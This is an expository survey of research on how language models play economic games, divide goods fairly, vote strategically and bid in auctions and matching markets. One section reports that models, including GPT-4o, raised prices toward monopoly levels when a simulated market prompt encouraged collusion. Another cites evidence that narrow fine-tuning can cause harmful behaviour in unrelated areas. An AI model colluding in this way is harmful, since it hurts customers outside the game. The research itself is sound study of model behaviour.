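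The evidence on path-dependence is less clear. Han and colleagues found that all five models tended to repeat their own previous choice, and that this tendency was stronger than their response to their partner's previous choice. This could be path-dependence, but the same pattern would appear if a persona made each copy stick to one option.

If Teo replied that generous models retrieve descriptions of fair behaviour instead of the classical solution, the theory would no longer predict a gap of zero, and it would be hard to find a result that contradicted it.

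### Training on human choices

Researchers can also change how a model plays by fine-tuning it, or training it further on chosen examples. The most direct approach is to train the model to reproduce recorded human answers. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the choices and reasons of participants in the original money request experiment. Afterwards, its distribution of answers was statistically indistinguishable from the human one.

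This showed that GPT-4o could learn the distribution, but not that it would behave like people in another game. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers fine-tuned on a large collection of human experiments, gave varied answers in the money request game, but they still didn't match people's. Adding three example answers to the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning because models mostly copied the examples.

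Training on larger datasets has produced some improvement. Teo cites work by Kolluri and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on past social science experiments and brought the models' answers 36% closer to the distribution of human answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) describes a similar project, SubPOP, where training on opinion surveys improved predictions of responses the model had not seen.

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) compares "decision models" with ordinary language models in seven games. It measures how far the simulated choices would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution. Three of the four decision models were closer to people than every ordinary model in the comparison, by about 9 to 20% of the range of possible choices, or 9 to 20 units in a game with choices from 0 to 100.

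Fine-tuning of this kind needs plenty of human data, though, and researchers often turn to simulated people because such data is scarce.

### Training on selfish and moral preferences

Lu and colleagues tried to give GPT-4o a specified set of preferences instead of human ones. They created a selfish version that maximises its own expected payoff and a moral version based on this formula:

U = (1 − κ) × expected payoff + κ × payoff if the other player used the same strategy

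The second term represents Immanuel Kant's idea that people should act as they would want everyone to act. They set κ (kappa) to 0.5.

The training examples were all prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. In one example, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and the other player 34. Each player is equally likely to move first. Lu and colleagues assumed, based on human play, that 33% of first movers cooperate, and that second movers cooperate 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% after defection.

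A selfish first mover expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting, so it cooperates. As second mover, it always defects. Averaged over both roles, this strategy has expected earnings of 51.2, and it would earn 62 if the other player used it too. Returning cooperation as second mover lowers expected earnings to 49.7, but a player would earn 81 if both did so. The moral version averages the two figures for each strategy, which gives (51.2 + 62) / 2 = 56.6 for the selfish one and (49.7 + 81) / 2 = 65.3 for the cooperative one, so it returns cooperation.

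Lu and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 sets of payoffs for which they had written out the reasoning and the best strategy. They then tested both versions on the prisoner's dilemma and on two games that were not in the training data.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
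| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts an unequal offer in the ultimatum game | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The training worked well in the prisoner's dilemma. It also changed behaviour in new games, but the models did not reliably apply the intended utility function to them. A selfish trustee should never return money, yet the selfish version did so more than half the time. In the most unequal ultimatum game, the selfish version rejected every time, even though a responder got 15 for accepting and 10 for rejecting. The moral version should also have accepted every offer, according to Lu and colleagues' own description of Kantian preferences.

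The two versions also differed in a simulated market with two competing firms. When the prompt encouraged competition, the selfish version charged the equilibrium price, the moral version charged less, and the original GPT-4o charged slightly more. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, all three raised their prices above the equilibrium. GPT-4o came close to a monopoly price, and the moral version raised its price the least. GPT-4o's generosity in simple games therefore did not prevent collusion, which hurts customers who are not players in the game.

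### Training with moral rewards

Reinforcement learning gives a model numerical rewards for the choices it tries and makes the rewarded choices more likely. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024) applied this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two kinds of moral reward, a deontological one based on the action itself and a utilitarian one based on its consequences. The training could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had developed earlier.

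The trained behaviour carried over to other games, but *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these were too similar to the training game to show general learning. In a harder test, *Pedagogical Games* trained a model only on numerical games, with no moral language, and found up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, not two-player games of reciprocity, and only when the difficulty of the games matched the model's ability.

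The effects of training can also carry over in unwanted ways. Affonso cites evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could make models easier for selfish opponents to exploit. A model trained to cooperate should therefore also face opponents who try to exploit it.

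### Why games are still useful, and how to check the results

The best argument for games is that theory specifies in advance which changes should matter. Multiplying every payoff by ten should change nothing for a player who cares only about payoffs, whereas it is hard to say how much a chatbot's advice should change when a user rephrases a question. Grok's swing from 27% to 91% is therefore informative, even though neither figure is its general cooperation rate. If an assistant bargains over both small and large sums, its users would want to know about such a swing. Games are also easy to repeat, and Affonso designed the set of 38 games for reuse as developers release new models.

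A sound study needs several wordings of each game, preferably in more than one language. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far results carry over from one wording to another. It changes only the descriptions of seven one-shot games, then trains one predictor of a model's choices on some descriptions and a second on the description being tested. If the first predicts the model's choices under the tested description nearly as well as the second, the wording matters little.

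Researchers should also include unfamiliar games. Gao and colleagues asked a model to reproduce the instructions, which is a quick test for recall, but a model may have learned a game without being able to recite its rules. Teo suggests searching major public datasets for a new game's payoffs and names before testing any model on it.

Researchers should test some payoff changes that ought to affect a model's behaviour and some that ought not to. They should also swap the option labels to rule out a preference for one label.

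Studies should report the full distribution of choices as well as the average. One model might give half every time, while another gives everything in half of the runs and nothing in the rest. Both give 50% on average, but only the first reliably divides equally. Averages over several models can also mislead, as the opposing trends in Han and colleagues' experiment show.

Finally, a study should check that the model understands the game. Before play, researchers can ask the model what each player would receive for every combination of choices, and which outcome it would prefer. The second question matters most when the payoffs are penalties, because a model can repeat every penalty correctly and still try to get the largest one.

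## How models divide goods between people

When a model acts as a planner and divides goods unequally among other people, either it applied a standard of fairness that tolerates the inequality, or it tried and failed to find a more equal division. Both happen, and the more likely explanation depends on the model.

### Standards for a fair division

Most experiments use goods that nobody can split, such as a bicycle or a painting. Each person puts a number on every good and values a bundle at the sum of its numbers. Write v_i(S) for the value that person i puts on a bundle S, A_i for the bundle that person i receives, and n for the number of people. The main standards of fairness are:

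- Envy-freeness: v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) for every two people i and j, so nobody prefers another person's bundle.
- Proportionality: each person gets at least 1/n of the value they put on all the goods together.
- Maximin share: each person gets at least as much as they could secure by sorting all the goods into n bundles and then receiving the worst one.
- Equitability: the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person, max v_i(A_i) − min v_i(A_i), is as small as possible.
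- Maximin: the smallest v_i(A_i) is as large as possible.

Economists also ask whether a division is efficient. Total welfare is the sum of everyone's v_i(A_i). An allocation is Pareto optimal if no other allocation makes somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The allocation with the highest total welfare is always Pareto optimal, but it may leave one person with nothing.

Equitability, maximin and total welfare compare one person's numbers with another's, so they make sense only if a value of 45 means the same thing for everyone. Envy-freeness, proportionality and the maximin share don't need this assumption, because each person judges every bundle by their own values.

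*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives a small example in which the standards conflict. Person 1 values goods A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35. Person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25. The planner may throw goods away.

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Thrown away | Values | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 45 and 40 | Envy-free |
| C | B | A | 35 and 40 | Envy-free |
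| C | A | B | 35 and 35 | Equitable |
| A | B and C | nothing | 45 and 65 | Maximin, Pareto optimal |
| A and C | B | nothing | 80 and 40 | Highest total welfare, Pareto optimal |

No allocation of all three goods is envy-free. Each person's values add up to 100, so anyone whose bundle is worth less than 50 to them would envy the other person. Neither person values any single good at 50 or more, so each would need at least two goods, and there are only three. Proportionality also requires that each person get at least 50, so it is impossible for the same reason, even if the planner discards a good.

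The planner has to discard a good to avoid envy. If Person 1 has A and Person 2 has B, giving C to Person 2 would add 25 to the value Person 2 receives and take nothing from Person 1. But Person 1 values A at 45 and B and C together at 55, so Person 1 would then envy Person 2.

The maximin share is easier to meet. Person 1's share is 45, which they can guarantee by putting A in one bundle and B and C in the other. Person 2's is 40, which they can guarantee by separating B from A and C. The maximin allocation and the allocation with the highest total welfare both give each person at least their maximin share.

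The equitable allocation gives both people 35, although both would be better off if one got 45 and the other 65. Throwing everything away would also leave them equal and free of envy, but few people would call that a good division, so researchers usually consider fairness and efficiency together.

### Models as planners

Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, who had asked people to propose fair divisions. Each problem has two or three recipients and three to six goods, and three of the ten problems include money. Hosseini and Khanna put each problem to four models 100 times and asked for the fairest allocation.

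The table shows the percentage of answers that met each standard. An answer can meet several at once.

| | Equitable | Envy-free | Maximin | Pareto optimal | Highest total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 68.7 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 54.1 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 71.0 | 36.2 |
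| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 39.7 | 16.8 |

People and models differed most in equitability. People proposed equitable allocations about four times as often as the models did, and the models proposed them mainly when the allocations were also envy-free. The table doesn't show that people care more about envy than about equality, because envy-free allocations are much easier to come across. For example, one problem has 28 envy-free allocations and only one that is perfectly equal.

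In another problem, with three recipients and four goods, the planner can give everyone a bundle worth 45. Another allocation, which is envy-free, gives them bundles worth 48, 60 and 52. Of the human respondents, 33% proposed the equal allocation and 28% proposed the 48, 60 and 52 allocation. GPT-4o proposed the equal allocation once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. Claude most often proposed the 48, 60 and 52 allocation, while Llama most often proposed one that gives the recipients 48, 20 and 97.

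In the problem with six goods, however, half of the people chose an allocation worth 52, 48 and 51 to the three recipients, and only 9% chose one worth 45 to each. They seem fairly willing to give up exact equality when the alternative is nearly equal and better for everyone.

The models neglected equality even when the gaps between people were large. Hosseini and Khanna changed the values in one problem so that the planner could give three recipients 50 each, or give them 60, 75 and 35. Claude chose the unequal option in 86 of 100 runs and the equal one in six. Llama never chose the equal option and mostly gave the recipients 60, 125 and 20.

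### Using money to even things out

Money can even out a division of goods that can't be split. In one problem, a planner can give three people one good each, which they value at 45, 40 and 45, and has 5 units of money left. Giving all the money to the second person puts everyone at 45. In the study, 55% of people chose this division, but GPT-4o chose it in only 8% of runs and Gemini in 2%. Claude and Llama never did.

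The planner must choose between using the money for equality and using it to remove envy. The third person values the first person's good at 50, and would prefer it to their own share without the 5 units. About 13% of people used the money to remove envy, as did Gemini in 4% of its runs.

Some of the models' failures are simpler. Suppose two people both value one good at 60 and another at 40, and the planner has 50 units of money. If each person gets one good, the planner can leave both with 75 by giving 15 to the person with the better good and 35 to the other. Every model except GPT-4o split the money equally. With one good each, that would leave one person with 85 and the other with 65, the same 20-point gap as between the goods.

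### Choosing a fair division from a list

Two of the models behaved very differently when they chose from a list of allocations instead of constructing their own. Hosseini and Khanna gave the models four or five options for each of five problems, drawn mainly from the most common human answers, and asked them to pick the fairest. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal option in more than 60% of runs on every problem. In the four-good problem above, it picked the equal option more than 80% of the time, though it had proposed that allocation only once in 100 attempts. Claude also usually picked the equal option, but Gemini and Llama did so less than 2% of the time.

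GPT-4o and Claude therefore seem to have failed mainly at finding equal allocations. According to their explanations, the models gave out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly. This method often produces an envy-free allocation or a high total, but it rarely produces equality, which depends on the total value of each person's bundle. There are 4^4 = 256 ways to divide four goods among three people when goods can also be discarded, and only one of them gives each person 45.

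Results from prompts that stated an explicit goal support this explanation. When told to make everyone equally well off, GPT-4o succeeded in 3% to 37% of runs, depending on the problem, and Claude succeeded in at most 12% on any problem. But Claude succeeded in at least 85% of runs on each of the four problems when told to maximize total welfare, which only requires giving each good to whoever values it most.

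Difficulty in finding equal allocations can't fully explain why Llama and Gemini divide goods unequally. When given five unequal options for one problem, Gemini picked the most unequal one in 93 of 100 runs and Llama in 73. GPT-4o and Claude usually picked the least unequal.

GPT-4o and Claude's preference for equality also depended on the prompt. Adding explanations of which standards each option met shifted Claude's most common choice to a maximin allocation in three of the five problems and GPT-4o's in two. When asked for the "most desirable" allocation, or simply for an allocation, instead of the fairest one, all four models mostly maximised total welfare.

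These models date from 2024. A current reasoning model could probably check 256 allocations without difficulty, which would make it easier to see which allocation it treats as fair. Until someone runs that test, the low rates of equality are better evidence of how the older models searched than of how current models would divide goods.

### Larger problems and real disputes

Ten hand-made problems are a narrow basis for conclusions about fairness. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) used tens of thousands of randomly generated problems with up to ten recipients, as well as 4,835 real cases from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things. According to *Don’t Try This at Home*, an earlier draft of the same study, most Spliddit cases involve three people, and most involve six goods.

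Envy-free allocations often don't exist, so Cookson and colleagues relied mainly on a weaker standard called envy-freeness up to one good. It allows a person to envy somebody else's bundle, as long as removing one good from that bundle would end the envy. There is always a way to allocate all the goods that meets this standard.

The researchers scored each allocation by how close the value people placed on their own bundle came to the value they placed on another person's bundle with one good removed. For example, suppose someone values their own bundle at 30 and another person's at 100, including one good worth 40. Without that good, the other bundle is worth 60, so the score for this pair is 30/60, or 50%. The allocation's score is the lowest score of any pair, so one badly treated person is enough to lower it.

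The table gives average scores, with similar measures for the other standards.

| | Envy-free up to one good | Envy-free | Maximin share | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 13% | 33% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 15% | 35% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 8% | 18% | 94% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 100% | 67% | 99% | 86% |

Spliddit uses the maximum Nash welfare algorithm, which chooses the allocation with the largest product of everyone's values. In the two-person example, it would choose 80 and 40 (a product of 3,200) over 45 and 65 (a product of 2,925). The product is zero if anyone gets nothing of value, so the algorithm gives everyone something of value whenever possible. It scores 6 to 8 points lower than the models on total welfare and at least 64 points higher on envy-freeness up to one good.

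The random problems were designed to make fairness and efficiency conflict. Some recipients' values added up to much more than others', so maximising total welfare meant giving those recipients most of the goods. As these differences grew, the models' fairness scores fell quickly while total welfare stayed high. The models did better on the Spliddit cases, where everyone's values add up to 1,000. A fixed total also limits how much people can gain by exaggerating their values, which a planner who only maximises total welfare would otherwise reward.

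The type of goods in the prompt, whether objects, family heirlooms or company machines, made little difference. The stated goal mattered more. Defining envy-freeness up to one good in the prompt raised the scores, but they still fell as recipients' totals diverged. Cookson and colleagues then presented the same task as a mathematical puzzle that mentioned neither fairness nor the allocation of goods. With this prompt, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini no longer fell, while Claude continued to favour total welfare. GPT-4o and Gemini could evidently apply the standard, and the researchers suggest that the word "fair" had led the two models to mix this standard with other ideas of fairness.

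Cookson and colleagues may have overestimated the models' preference for efficiency, because they told the models to return only a list matching each good with a recipient, without any reasoning. Hosseini and Khanna found that demanding such a list straight away changed the most common allocation in three of ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. It also made several models more likely to give each good to whoever valued it most, probably because the format goes through the goods one by one.

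*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), in which models shared out work instead of goods, reports that most models favoured efficiency even when this caused severe inequality. Limiting the length of their answers strengthened this tendency, so more room to reason seems to reduce the preference for efficiency without removing it. Threats and temptations in the prompt made the allocations fairer but less efficient.

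### When the model receives a share

In some of their problems, Hosseini and Khanna gave the planner a stake in the division by making the planner one of the recipients. People's answers did not change significantly as a result, but the models' answers did, and in no consistent direction. In one problem, GPT-4o's most common allocation gave one recipient a value of 60 when GPT-4o was an outsider and 20 when it was that recipient. In another, the same change raised the recipient's value from 43 to 52.

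*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) put models only in the recipient's position. It reused an experiment from *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025), in which 150 people each judged ten divisions of pirate treasure, each with ten items split among four pirates. For each person, the researchers ran each model once on the same questions in the same order, which gave 1,500 responses per model.

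In one example, a pirate values the whole treasure at $241 and receives items worth $58, slightly less than a quarter. The pirate values the other three bundles at $17, $73 and $93. The division is neither proportional nor envy-free, but the pirate would not envy the $73 and $93 bundles if each lost its most valuable item. Some participants had to say whether their share was acceptable. Others could keep it or swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping it as judging it fair.

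The table shows how often people and four of the models judged a division fair. In the maximin share column, the recipient's bundle was worth less than a quarter of the total, and in the last column, the recipient always preferred somebody else's bundle.

| | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Envy-free up to one good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 46% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 42% | 34% |
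| Phi-4 | 97% | 64% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 0.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 47% | 0.7% | 4% |

DeepSeek-70B responded much as people did, but the newer and more capable models distinguished much more sharply between fairness standards. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted every envy-free division and almost none that met only a weaker standard.

These percentages combine two questions that measure slightly different things. People kept their bundle 31% of the time when they could swap, but called their share acceptable 73% of the time. Someone who swaps for a better bundle may want more without thinking the original division unfair.

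The clearest evidence of stricter standards comes from the version in which recipients saw only their own bundle and judged whether it was acceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every proportional share, meaning one worth at least a quarter of the total, but only 2% of those that fell short by less than one item. Hosseini and colleagues found that people accepted 85% of proportional shares and 78% of those that fell just short, a difference that was not statistically significant.

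Overall, the models gave the same answer as the matched person in 55% to 67% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate and Phi-4, a much smaller model, had the highest. No model could have reached 100%, because people who saw the same question often disagreed. If three out of four people accept a share, a model that always gives the same answer to that question can match at most 75% of them. Agreement was highest for very large and very small shares, where people also agree with one another.

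### Swaps that help somebody else

In one version of the experiment, recipients also knew how much the other pirates valued each bundle, so they could see whether a swap would help both sides, help only themselves, or help the other pirate at their own expense.

When a swap that benefited both sides was available, people took it in 48% of cases and the models in at least 80%. People made swaps that helped only the other pirate in 17% of cases, Gemma 3 did so in 2%, and the other six models never did. These models did not show the generosity that many models show in the dictator game.

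However, the result for unselfish swaps depends on very few cases. The percentages are consistent with 7 out of 41 for people and 1 out of 41 for Gemma. Some of the seven may have been mistakes by participants who misread the values, so it is uncertain how many people meant to give something up.

Not all the models were more selfish than people. People took 72% of the swaps that helped them and hurt the other pirate, while Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra took more than 99%. DeepSeek-R1 took only 35%, though it never gave anything up to help another pirate.

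The question seems to determine which standard a model applies. Han, Hosseini and colleagues had another model classify the written reasoning of three models. When recipients saw only their own bundle, the reasoning was mostly about whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they could swap, the reasoning was mostly about their own payoff, unless the division was envy-free. Replacing the pirates with siblings or refugees changed little. Describing the recipient as generous had uneven effects, and made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject most shares worth at least half of the treasure.

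### Why fine-tuning copied the commonest answer

Han, Hosseini and colleagues also tried to bring two models' answers closer to people's by fine-tuning them on 1,190 of the human answers, then tested them on 310 answers to questions that were not in the training data. Phi-4 agreed with people more often on whether a share was acceptable, but only because most people had answered yes and it now always did so, however the goods were divided. Gemma 3's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%.

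The researchers blame the small dataset. The 1,500 human answers cover 372 questions, or about four answers per question, and people often disagree on the same question. A model can learn from such data that most answers are yes much more easily than it can learn which features of a division make people say no.

The test setup probably contributed as well, because the researchers set Phi-4 to always give its most likely answer. Even if the model had correctly learned that 70% of people would accept a share, it would answer yes in 100% of runs, so its answers would not show that people disagree.

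Measuring agreement person by person also rewards this behaviour. Suppose 70% of people accept a share. A model that always accepts matches 70% of them, while a model that accepts 70% of the time reproduces the human distribution exactly but matches only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Researchers who want a model to represent people's disagreement should therefore sample many answers and compare their distribution with the human one, as Gao and colleagues did for the money request game.

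### Whether human judgement is the right standard

Most of these studies treat a difference between models and people as a shortcoming of the models. There are good reasons to take human judgement seriously. Hosseini (2023) argues in *The Fairness Fair* that fair solutions should reflect how people perceive outcomes, as well as meeting formal conditions. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues cite an older argument by Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel that a theory of justice has to stand up to "observed ethical judgments and moral intuitions". In practice, people may also reject a division they consider unfair, whatever formal conditions it meets.

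But people don't agree on one answer that a model could match. In the problem with four goods, no more than a third of respondents supported any one allocation. People's judgements also depend on the question, as the gap between 73% and 31% shows. Participants in the pirate experiment came mostly from the United States and Canada, and people elsewhere may judge differently.

The most popular answer can also be worse for everyone it affects. In the four-good problem, the largest group of respondents chose an allocation that gives each recipient 45, when another would give them 48, 60 and 52. A supporter of equality could reply that large gaps cause resentment, which these numbers don't measure. Some respondents may also not have noticed the allocation that gives everyone more. They had to construct their answers, as the models did at first, and nobody knows what they would have picked from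 a list. Their proposals are therefore not directly comparable with the models' choices from a list.

Formal standards alone can't determine which division to choose, because no allocation in the two-person example meets all of them. They also leave out need, merit and past disadvantage, which often matter most when people divide an inheritance or emergency supplies. They are more useful for ruling out bad options. A planner can always find an allocation that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one good, so a division that meets neither standard needs another justification.

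Asking a model to choose between principles doesn't help much either. In a library funding example from *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), model answers described favouring small rural branches as morally justifiable, and favouring the busiest ones as possibly justifiable too.

A more promising approach is to let the people concerned choose the standard and have a conventional algorithm find the allocation. Cookson and colleagues suggest that a language model could still interpret the situation, for example by noticing from the descriptions that two goods are substitutes. If a model makes the decision itself, Han, Hosseini and colleagues recommend that it report which standard it applied. They also warn against assuming that a strict standard is safe. When no envy-free division exists, a model that insists on one may turn down a share that the person it represents would have been happy to accept.

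## Language models in voting and matching

In the experiments on dividing goods, the planner knew how much each person valued everything. In practice, people have to report their preferences or have a model do it, and a false report sometimes gets a better result than a true one. Such strategic misreporting is a problem in elections and in matching, which assigns people to places such as schools or jobs without using prices.

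### When a false vote pays

Under plurality rule, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Suppose four voters split evenly between A and B, ties go to A, and a fifth voter ranks C first, B second and A last. If the fifth voter honestly votes for C, then A wins the tie with B. The fifth voter gets a better result by voting for B, which then wins.

Switching to a different voting rule cannot rule out such cases. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting under any rule that meets these conditions:

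- There are at least three options, and each of them wins under some combination of ballots.
- The rule is deterministic, so the same ballots always produce the same single winner.
- No voter is a dictator, whose favourite wins whatever the others do.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.

Dropping a condition of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem can make honest voting safe, usually with some drawback. Under majority rule with only two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. If officials draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, lying never helps, but a single eccentric ballot can decide the election. The theorem does not establish how often a voter could gain from a false ballot, or whether the voter could find one that works.

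### A benchmark for strategic voting

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether language models can find such ballots. The benchmark has 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options. The model receives a true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, then casts a ballot.

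A program called an oracle works out who would win under every ballot the model could cast. There are at most 120 possible rankings, or 32 sets of options under approval voting, so the oracle can check them all. The researchers therefore don't need to judge the model's explanation to know whether its ballot helped. Half of the elections offer a profitable false ballot and half do not, which allows four separate measures:

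- the discovery rate, or how often the model's ballot improves the outcome when an improvement is possible
- the optimal rate, or how often the ballot achieves the best possible outcome in those elections
- the near-miss rate, or how often the model casts a false ballot that gains nothing although another would have
- the false manipulation rate, or how often the model casts a false ballot when none could help.

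A voter can gain by voting strategically and still miss the best ballot. Suppose four voters choose A, B, D and E under plurality rule, ties go to A, and a fifth voter ranks the options C, B, D, E, A from best to worst. An honest vote for C creates a tie, so A wins. Voting for D makes D win, which the fifth voter prefers to A, but voting for B makes B win, which the voter prefers to D.

The paper gives results for simple baselines but none for language models. A voter who picks a valid ballot at random improves the outcome in 22% of the elections where improvement is possible, so a model would have to do clearly better than that to show strategic skill. The random voter's false manipulation rate is 93%.

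That last measure is rather strict. Only first place counts under plurality, but Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues ask for a full ranking and count any departure from the true one as false, so a model that was careless about the lower places would look dishonest. With five options, 24 rankings put the voter's real favourite first, and 23 of them would count as false even though they have the same effect as the honest ballot.

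The benchmark also covers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, and the Borda count, which gives options points based on their place in each ranking. Random ballots succeed most often under instant-runoff voting (30%) and least often under the Borda count (13%). But when other researchers trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information, the Borda count was comparatively easy to exploit and instant-runoff voting was hard. The number of ballots that would work apparently doesn't reliably predict how easily a voter can find one.

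The model sees every other ballot, so even a high score would not show that it could manipulate a real election. In card games, leading models responded almost perfectly to a strategy they were told about, but less well to one they had to guess.

The researchers plan to test four prompts, in which they ask for a sincere vote, ask for the best achievable winner, mention that honest voting matters, or describe the model as an expert in voting theory. Comparing the results should help to distinguish models that cannot find an advantageous lie from models that find one but don't use it.

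### Votes that change with the presentation

A model's votes can also be unreliable when it isn't voting strategically. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which local projects to fund. The models differed from people in how many projects they approved, which projects they preferred, how self-interested their votes were and how consistently they voted under different voting methods. Their votes also depended on the order of the projects, the persona in the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

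These results come from early models. They don't show misreporting, because a model without a stated ranking has no true preference to misreport. But they point to a risk when many voters use the same model. If the model favours projects near the top of the list, it will shift all their votes in the same direction. People make such errors too, but theirs are more likely to differ from person to person. *LLM Voting* also found the models' choices less diverse than people's.

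### Auctions where honesty is optimal

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to many auctions and matching problems, because participants care only about what they receive or pay, which limits the preferences they can have. Some rules for these problems are strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, are an example. Suppose a bidder values an item at $30. If the highest rival bid is $25, any bid above $25 wins the item for $25, and a bid of $20 misses out on a $5 gain. If the highest rival bid is $35, a bid of $40 wins the item at a $5 loss. The bid determines only whether the bidder wins, not the price, so bidding $30 is always at least as good as any other bid.

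Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared five models with people in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. The table shows how far bids were from the bidders' true values, as a percentage of the average value. The human figure is approximate because the researchers reconstructed it from published summaries.

| Bidder | Average distance from true value | Usual direction of error |
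|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | almost no errors |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | too low |
| People | 5.6% | too high |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | too high |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | too low |

The low bids seem to come from using a strategy that suits a different kind of auction. *Engineering Simplicity*, which tested four older models, also collected the short plans they wrote before bidding. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. This works well in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bid. But GPT-4o planned to bid below value about equally often in first-price, second-price and third-price auctions (66%, 68% and 60% of plans), although the equilibrium bid in a third-price auction is above the item's value.

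An ascending auction removes most of these errors. The price rises step by step, and bidders only have to decide whether to stay in. When Shah and colleagues converted a sealed-bid auction to this format, GPT-4o's average error fell from 10.7% to 0.8%. GPT-5 mini never produced a usable result, because it stated the optimal strategy instead of answering at each price.

Newer models usually bid honestly, but for some of them this still depends on how the auction is described. *Engineering Simplicity* also tested a rewording of the same rule, in which each bidder faces a "price to win" equal to the highest bid by anyone else. GPT-5 still bid its exact value. Claude Sonnet 5, which had also done so under the usual description, now bid an average of $8.70 away from its value, with values between $0 and $49. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, although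 this was not a first-price auction.

Honesty also varies between models from a single developer. In an experiment in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, models bid under a strategy-proof rule for an item they valued at 90. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B's was exactly 90 only once and ranged from 75 to 100. The item still went to the right bidder every time, so the difference was visible only in the bids.

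### Honest rankings for school places

Many school systems assign places by deferred acceptance. Students apply to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, where they can displace students with lower priority. This continues until no school rejects anyone. The result is stable, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to what they have.

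The Boston mechanism is similar, except that every acceptance is final. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal all rank schools X, Y and Z in that order, and each school has one place. Cal has the highest priority at X, and Ana has priority over Ben at Y. If everyone is honest, both rules send Cal to X, Ana to Y and Ben to Z.

Suppose Ben falsely lists Y first. Under the Boston mechanism, Y admits him in the first round. After X rejects Ana, she ends up at Z because Y is already full, even though she has higher priority at Y than Ben. Under deferred acceptance, Y keeps Ben only until Ana applies, so he still ends up at Z and gains nothing by lying.

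*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit rankings in markets with five applicants and five places. The models knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies easier to find. The table shows how often models and people reported their true ranking.

| Rule | Is honesty always optimal? | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
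| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |

In random serial dictatorship, applicants take turns in a random order to choose from the remaining places. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance gives some applicants a better place than ordinary deferred acceptance does, but applicants can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. The comparison with people is fairest for the two forms of deferred acceptance, where the models received the same instructions as the human participants.

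The rule and its dominant strategy sometimes appeared in the models' reasoning, although neither was in the prompts, so some of the honest rankings probably come from recall. Recall is less of a problem here than in the beauty contest, where the textbook answer can lose to naive opponents. Under a strategy-proof rule, an honest ranking is the best choice against any opponents.

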